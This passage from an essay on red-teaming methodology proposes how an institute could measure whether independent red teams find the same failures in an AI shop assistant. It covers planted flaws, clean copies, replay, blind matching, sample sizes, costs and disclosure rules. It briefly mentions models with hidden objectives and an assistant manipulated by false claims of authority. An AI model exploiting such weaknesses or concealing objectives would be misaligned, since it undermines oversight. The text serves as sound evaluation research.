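The variance measures how much the failures differ in difficulty. In the example with 20 easy and 80 hard failures, a team misses 80 per cent of the failures on average. If all failures were equally difficult, two teams would both miss 64 of the 100. The variance of 0.09 adds 9 more, for the total of 73 in the table. The misses are independent only when every failure is equally difficult, and Eckhardt and Lee consider the equivalent condition unlikely in most software.

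### The case for different methods

Which failures are hard to find may depend on the method a team uses. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extends the model to two teams that use different methods. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which is negative if one method tends to find the failures that the other tends to miss. In that case, the two teams together miss fewer failures than independent teams would.

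They illustrate this with an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults taken from real projects. Of the students whose results they used, 27 looked for faults by reading the code and 36 by testing how the program behaved. The two groups tended to miss different faults. For example, 94 per cent of the testers missed one fault that only 15 per cent of the readers missed, while 81 per cent of the readers missed another that only 28 per cent of the testers missed.

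The students worked alone, but we can use their miss rates to calculate how pairs would have done and how many faults capture–recapture would estimate from each pair's expected overlap. The true number of faults is 16.

| Pair | Faults that both would miss | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 24.4% | 13.4 |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 12.6 |
| One of each | 18.9% | 17.0 |

The mixed pair would miss the fewest faults, even though testers were worse than readers on average. Its estimate would also be closest to the truth, and slightly too high instead of too low. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 16 faults, all of which either method could in principle detect. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that writing programs in different ways improves reliability, but no agreement on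 how much.

To test a chatbot, the shop might combine people who talk to it with an automated search, or hire one team that knows about fraud and another that knows about furniture. *AuditBench* suggests that smaller differences can also help, since one extra tool changed which hidden behaviours its agent was good at finding. Teams that use the same method under different names, or the same model with a new prompt, may differ much less in what they find.

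Two people using the same method can miss fewer faults than a mixed pair if that method is much better than the other. If code readers missed 10 per cent of faults and testers missed 60 per cent, and no fault was harder to find than any other, two readers would both miss 1 per cent, while a reader and a tester would both miss 6 per cent. Littlewood and colleagues show that dividing the work evenly is best when repeated use of each method would be equally effective. A developer would need to know roughly how well each method works before deciding how to divide the work.

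## What would a replicated red-teaming study need?

A study of whether red teams find the same failures would need at least eight teams for each method it compares and about 60 planted flaws. Comparing two methods would take roughly 5,000 hours of work. Chemists have long run similar studies by sending identical samples to several laboratories, and much of their procedure would work for red teams. The main difference is that a laboratory reports a number for each sample, while a red team reports a list of failures that depends on what it thought to look for.

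Suppose a government institute runs such a study on the furniture shop's assistant, which is small enough to copy and control. The institute wants to know how often teams agree and why they differ.

### Three comparisons

Horwitz (1994), in *Nomenclature of Interlaboratory Analytical Studies*, distinguishes studies of how consistent a method is, in which all laboratories follow the same written method, from studies of how well laboratories perform, in which each laboratory chooses its own. Horwitz advises against pursuing both aims in one study, so the institute needs a separate group of teams for each. It also needs each team to search twice, because two searches by the same team will differ too.

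The results in this table are invented. They concern planted flaws, of which each search finds 30 per cent on average.

| Comparison | What can differ | Flaws that only one search finds | Any-two agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same team again | Chance, in the target's replies and the team's choices | 20% | 50% |
| Different teams, one method | Chance and people | 26% | 40% |
| Different teams, own methods | Chance, people and methods | 34% | 28% |

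When the same team searches twice, its results differ on 20 per cent of the flaws. Using different teams adds 6 percentage points, and letting them choose their own methods adds another 8, bringing the total to 34 per cent. More than half of that disagreement would remain if the shop hired the same team twice.

The subtraction follows a formula in Horwitz (1995), in *Protocol for the Design, Conduct and Interpretation of Method-Performance Studies*:

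*s*R² = *s*r² + *s*L²

Here *s*R² is the variance between results from different laboratories, *s*r² is the variance between repeated results from one laboratory, and *s*L² is the variance added by differences between laboratories. When a team either finds a flaw or misses it, each total variance is half the share of flaws on which two searches disagree. With a shared method, this gives 0.13 = 0.10 + 0.03.

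The formula works here only because the institute knows which planted flaws both searches missed. For failures that nobody planted, the institute has to match findings by hand and report any-two agreement. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results — Part 1*, the general standard for such studies, covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. ISO's basic procedure also assumes that several laboratories already use a standard method regularly, and red teaming has no such method.

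A human team can't easily repeat a search because its members remember what worked. For laboratories, Horwitz prefers sending two nearly identical samples and having each tested once. The institute could similarly bring its teams back after three months to test assistants with close variants of some earlier flaws. For example, an assistant that had accepted any user's claim to be the store manager might now accept any user's claim to be the regional director. A team that found the original flaw would probably try the variant sooner, so the results would still overstate how repeatable the teams' searches are.

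### Freeze the target and fix the conditions

The institute saves the model's weights, instructions, filters, tools and product data, and gives every team its own copies. If the model runs only on a company's servers, the company has to agree not to change that version. The institute can check for changes by sending the same few hundred test messages every day. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — General requirements for the competence of proficiency testing providers* (2023) requires organisers to show that samples will not change significantly during a comparison, or to allow for the change when they evaluate the results.

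All teams should test at the same time, so that an unnoticed change to the model affects them equally. If an update reaches the study copies anyway, the affected teams should redo that whole part of the study. A developer that learns of a dangerous failure can fix the public product immediately and leave the study copies unchanged.

All teams have the same scope, access and hours. Each team has three testers, who spend one eight-hour day on each copy. Teams in the shared-method group also get the same tools and written instructions, since changing the instructions alone can change what an automated red team achieves. The other teams choose their own tools and decide how to divide the work.

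The institute should draw teams at random from all qualified teams, since a study of only the best ones would be a poor guide to the team a developer is likely to hire. Horwitz's protocol requires eight laboratories, or five if no more can be found. If only a few teams can do the work, the study can include them all, but its results may not apply to new teams.

The teams must not communicate, and it helps if they do not know who else is taking part. The institute can later search the teams' logs for copied prompts. It should also ask which AI models the teams use, because two automated teams built on the same model may miss the same failures even without communicating.

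Paying teams a fixed fee is better than paying them per finding, which would encourage them to submit many easy failures. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators working inside AI companies to refuse any payment that depends on what they find.

### Plant some flaws, but not in every copy

The institute plants 60 flaws, ten in each of six copies of the assistant, and leaves a seventh copy without any. It first checks that the original assistant has none of these flaws, so that each one is present in one copy and absent from the other six. Teams get the copies in random order and do not know how many flaws each contains. They report every flaw they find, planted or not, so the same testing time also serves as an open search for flaws that were not planted.

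The number 60 comes from *MIL HDBK 1823A* (2009), a US military handbook on detecting cracks in engine and aircraft parts. It recommends testing inspectors on at least 60 flaws when each result is recorded only as a hit or a miss, and notes that 120 would give considerably more precise results. It also recommends including at least three times as many places without a flaw, to discourage guessing and measure false alarms.

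The institute's design has six absences for every planted flaw, which gives each team 360 opportunities for a false alarm. If a team raises none, its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 1 per cent. The handbook sets a minimum of 100 opportunities when the required rate is under 1 per cent. That seems too low, because a team with a true rate of 3 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in 100 opportunities.

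Flaws that every team finds, or that no team finds, provide little information about how teams differ, so most should be moderately hard to find, with some easy and some hard. AI failures have no unit of size, as cracks do in millimetres, but the institute could record how unusual a message has to be to trigger the flaw and how often the assistant then fails. A flaw is easier to find if the assistant gives a 60 per cent discount to one in two people who claim to be the manager than if it does so for one in fifty. A pilot with an extra team would show whether the flaws are about as hard as intended.

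Planted flaws may still be unlike natural ones. Ideally, according to the handbook, the test uses real parts that cracked in service. A developer can do something similar by restoring failures it found and repaired in earlier versions. Those failures are real, but they include only ones that somebody managed to find. The institute should therefore report agreement on planted and natural failures separately. If teams agree on 45 per cent of one kind and 20 per cent of the other, the planted flaws were probably poor substitutes for natural ones.

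Teams may also work harder when they know they are in a study. Under ISO/IEC's standard, participants should treat test samples like routine work. The standard also describes blind tests, in which laboratories can't tell a test sample from a customer's. Red teams could agree that one of their commissions over the next year will be a test, without knowing which one.

### Log, replay, match and judge

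The institute records every message, reply, setting and time, including those from failed attempts. When a team misses a flaw, researchers can use these logs to tell whether the team never tried anything relevant, tried and was unlucky, or made the assistant fail without noticing. A final report alone would not distinguish these cases, because it would omit the flaw in all three.

Next, the institute replays each finding 20 times from a fresh start, because the assistant's replies vary. A failure that occurs in one attempt in five will almost certainly recur at least once, but one that occurs in one attempt in fifty has only a 33 per cent chance. So a finding that does not recur is unconfirmed, but not necessarily wrong. Long conversations are harder to replay because the assistant may answer differently early on, and the tester's next message may then no longer make sense. For those, the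 institute also restarts from a saved point just before the failure.

Replaying a finding shows how reliably the assistant fails, but not whether the team would find the failure again. Horwitz makes the same distinction for laboratories. A chemist who puts the same prepared solution through an instrument twice learns only about the instrument. To measure the variation in the whole analysis, the chemist has to start again from the original sample.

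Two people then match the findings independently, without knowing which team wrote which report. An assistant rewrites the reports in a common format so that a team's style does not identify it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report that could serve as this format. The institute can present its list of planted flaws as another team's report, so that the matchers do not treat it as the answer key.

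The study must set its matching rules before anyone sees the findings. The rules should specify whether two findings match by mechanism or by kind of harm, and how to handle partial matches. A third person settles disagreements about matches, and the institute publishes how often they occurred.

A separate panel of five rates the severity of each failure on the merged list. The panel does not know how many teams reported each one, because members might otherwise assume that a failure seven teams found must be serious.

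The institute also writes its statistical analysis in advance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares AI safety testing with early drug trials. Medicine began to require preregistered plans and sample sizes calculated to be adequate after failures such as thalidomide.

Horwitz's protocol for chemists removes laboratories whose results are statistical outliers, up to two in nine, but this rule is unsuitable for red teams. An extreme measurement of the fat in cheese is probably a mistake, whereas a red team with an unusual list of failure modes may have found what the other teams missed. The institute should keep such a team in the analysis and show how the results change without it.

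### How many teams and flaws?

If each team independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding a given failure, the chance that at least one team finds it is 83 per cent with five teams (1 − 0.7⁵) and 96 per cent with nine. Shared blind spots lower these figures considerably. In each column below, a single team finds 30 per cent of the failures on average.

| Teams | All failures equally hard | A quarter that no team can find, the rest at 40% | Half at 55%, half at 5% |
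|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 48% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 60% |
| 9 | 96% | 74% | 68% |

If each team has a 5 per cent chance of finding a failure, a study would need 45 teams for a 90 per cent chance that at least one finds it. Adding more teams of the same kind is therefore a very expensive way to find hard failures.

The institute also has to decide how precisely it wants to measure the average detection rate. Suppose, as in the invented example of teams with their own methods, that the true average is 30 per cent. Teams' own rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the rates at which teams find different flaws have a standard deviation of 20. With *t* teams and *f* flaws, the variance of the measured average is about

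0.01/*t* + 0.04/*f* + 0.16/(*tf*)

The last term covers luck and some teams' skill at finding particular flaws. For 8 teams and 60 flaws, the variance is 0.00225 and the standard error is 4.7 points, so the 95 per cent interval is about 9 points either way.

| Teams | 20 flaws | 60 flaws | 120 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±15 points | ±11 points | ±10 points |
| 8 | ±13 points | ±9 points | ±8 points |
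| 16 | ±11 points | ±7 points | ±6 points |

Eight teams and 60 flaws are a reasonable minimum. The interval of 21 to 39 per cent is wide, but narrow enough to clearly distinguish teams that find about a third of the flaws from teams that find most of them. Doubling the number of teams would narrow it more than doubling the number of flaws to 120, which would hardly change it. With so few teams, a more careful calculation would make all the intervals somewhat wider.

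With eight teams in each group, the study could detect only large differences between the two methods, because the difference in their detection rates would be uncertain by roughly 12 points either way. To calculate the interval around any-two agreement, the institute can resample whole teams and flaws at random, as Carpentier and colleagues did with patients.

### What would it cost?

The search for one method takes eight teams roughly 168 hours each, and the repeat search for two more copies takes each team roughly 48 hours.

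| Task | One method | Two methods |
|---|---|---|
| Plant and check 80 flaws, including 20 variants for the repeat search | 640 | 640 |
| Pilot with one extra team | 168 | 168 |
| Main search | 1,344 | 2,688 |
| Repeat search | 384 | 768 |
| Match findings | 200 | 400 |
| Judge severity | 80 | 120 |
| Plan, monitor, replay, analyse and report | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 3,116 | 5,184 |

At $100 an hour, the study of two methods would cost about $520,000. That is too much for a furniture shop, but the shop could use the institute's results to decide how many teams to hire. Testing an advanced general-purpose model would cost much more, because one day per copy would be far too short and some testers would have to be experts in fields such as biology.

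Automated teams are much cheaper. If each search cost $108, as a full scan with GPT-5.5 did in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study of software flaws, 16 automated teams could search all nine copies for about $16,000. This would be a sensible first study, but it could not show how much human teams differ.

In a smaller human study, five teams could search two copies with ten flaws each and one clean copy in 360 hours. The detection rate would be uncertain by 15 percentage points either way, so the institute should treat this study as a trial of the procedure. ISO/IEC's standard also allows pilot comparisons that do not evaluate the participants.

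### Does a shared method narrow the search?

Giving every team the same method could raise agreement by making them all look in the same places, and together they could miss more flaws as a result. In the invented example, any-two agreement is 40 per cent with a shared method and 28 per cent when teams choose their own. Each team finds 30 per cent of the flaws alone in either case, but two teams together find 43 per cent with a shared method and 47 per cent with their own.

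The gap could be larger in practice, or a good shared method could improve weak teams enough to reverse it, so the institute should report how many distinct failures each group finds as well as how much its teams agree. A regulator that rewarded only agreement would favour the method with the narrowest search.

It seems best to standardise the target, scope, hours and records so that the teams' results are comparable, but let each team choose how to do most of its searching. Each team could spend a quarter of its time on a common checklist covering the harms everyone agrees are important, and the rest searching as it likes. The checklist would show whether teams get the same results when they try the same things, and the free search would show whether they think of the same things to try.

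### What would a later team need to know?

To repeat a red-teaming study, a later team needs the exact model version, system instructions, settings, tools and filters. It also needs the testers' full instructions, their backgrounds, how many hours they worked and how much they used each tool. To compare results, it needs the logs, the number of times each finding recurred, and the rules for judging what counts as a failure and whether two findings match. A table showing which team found which failure would let readers recalculate any measure of agreement between teams.

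Feffer and colleagues show how detailed the documentation has to be, even for an automated search. They report their random seeds, temperature, instruction templates and revision prompt, and they name every model and any compression of its weights. A human team cannot fix a seed, so it needs more detailed logs.

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, such as a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon. The institute can still publish a code number for each one, along with its general category, its severity, its recurrence rate and the teams that found it. Matchers with security clearance can compare the full versions. Outsiders would have to trust the matchers, but they could check the study's calculations against the published data. Longpre and Appel propose a coordination centre that would pass flaw reports to every affected developer. Such a centre might also give teams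 temporary access to restricted findings they want to replay.

As of late 2026, the law requires much less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, and its voluntary code of practice calls for reproducible evaluations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments for new frontier models and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Neither law requires a second team to repeat the tests. Companies still largely decide how much detail to put in their system cards, the reports they publish about new models.

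Standards are also incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* is meant to help developers run traceable, repeatable tests and keep standard records. The planned part on red teaming will cover how to plan and carry out an exercise, but DIN, the German standards body, still lists it with only a planned document number in its project entry, *Artificial intelligence*.

News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. In a letter, AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. Sharing these differences would make disagreements visible, but evaluators who study different risks under different conditions would not be replicating each other's work.

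Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in a White House deal on AI and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer. But regular tests with planted flaws would be one way to check auditors, much as laboratories already have to show they can analyse a sample whose contents the organiser knows.

### Pooling, confirming and stopping

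A developer that wants to fix as many failures as possible should pool the teams' lists and keep every finding that recurs when replayed, including those that only one team reported. Low agreement helps here, provided the findings are real, because each team is adding findings that the others missed.

Agreement between teams is more useful for confirming a conclusion that nobody can check with a replay, such as a claim that a model has a hidden objective. The claim is more credible if three teams reach it from different evidence than if one does, provided they worked separately. The study also has to show that such teams rarely make the same false claim about a copy of the model without one.

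The results can also help a developer decide when to stop. Kaur uses invented rates to calculate how much a clean report should reassure a developer. If a team draws harmful behaviour out of 90 per cent of unacceptably risky systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, a clean report divides the odds that the system is too risky by nine. If the team still succeeds on 90 per cent of risky systems but also on 85 per cent of acceptable ones, a clean report divides those odds by only 1.5. Developers therefore need to know how teams perform on both kinds of system, which is another reason to include clean copies.

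If the teams' results were independent, two clean reports of the more informative kind would divide the odds that a system is risky by 81. But the second report adds no reassurance if both teams always miss the same 10 per cent of risky systems.

Capture–recapture estimates can help too, but they tend to be too low when some failures are much harder to find than others. A developer should therefore set a stopping rule in advance, based on how many teams in a row find nothing new and serious. Two teams would be too few. If each has a 30 per cent chance of finding a failure, both will miss it 49 per cent of the time, and it takes nine teams to get that below 5 per cent. If each team's chance is only 5 per cent, it takes 59, so the developer would do better to hire a team with a different method long before then.
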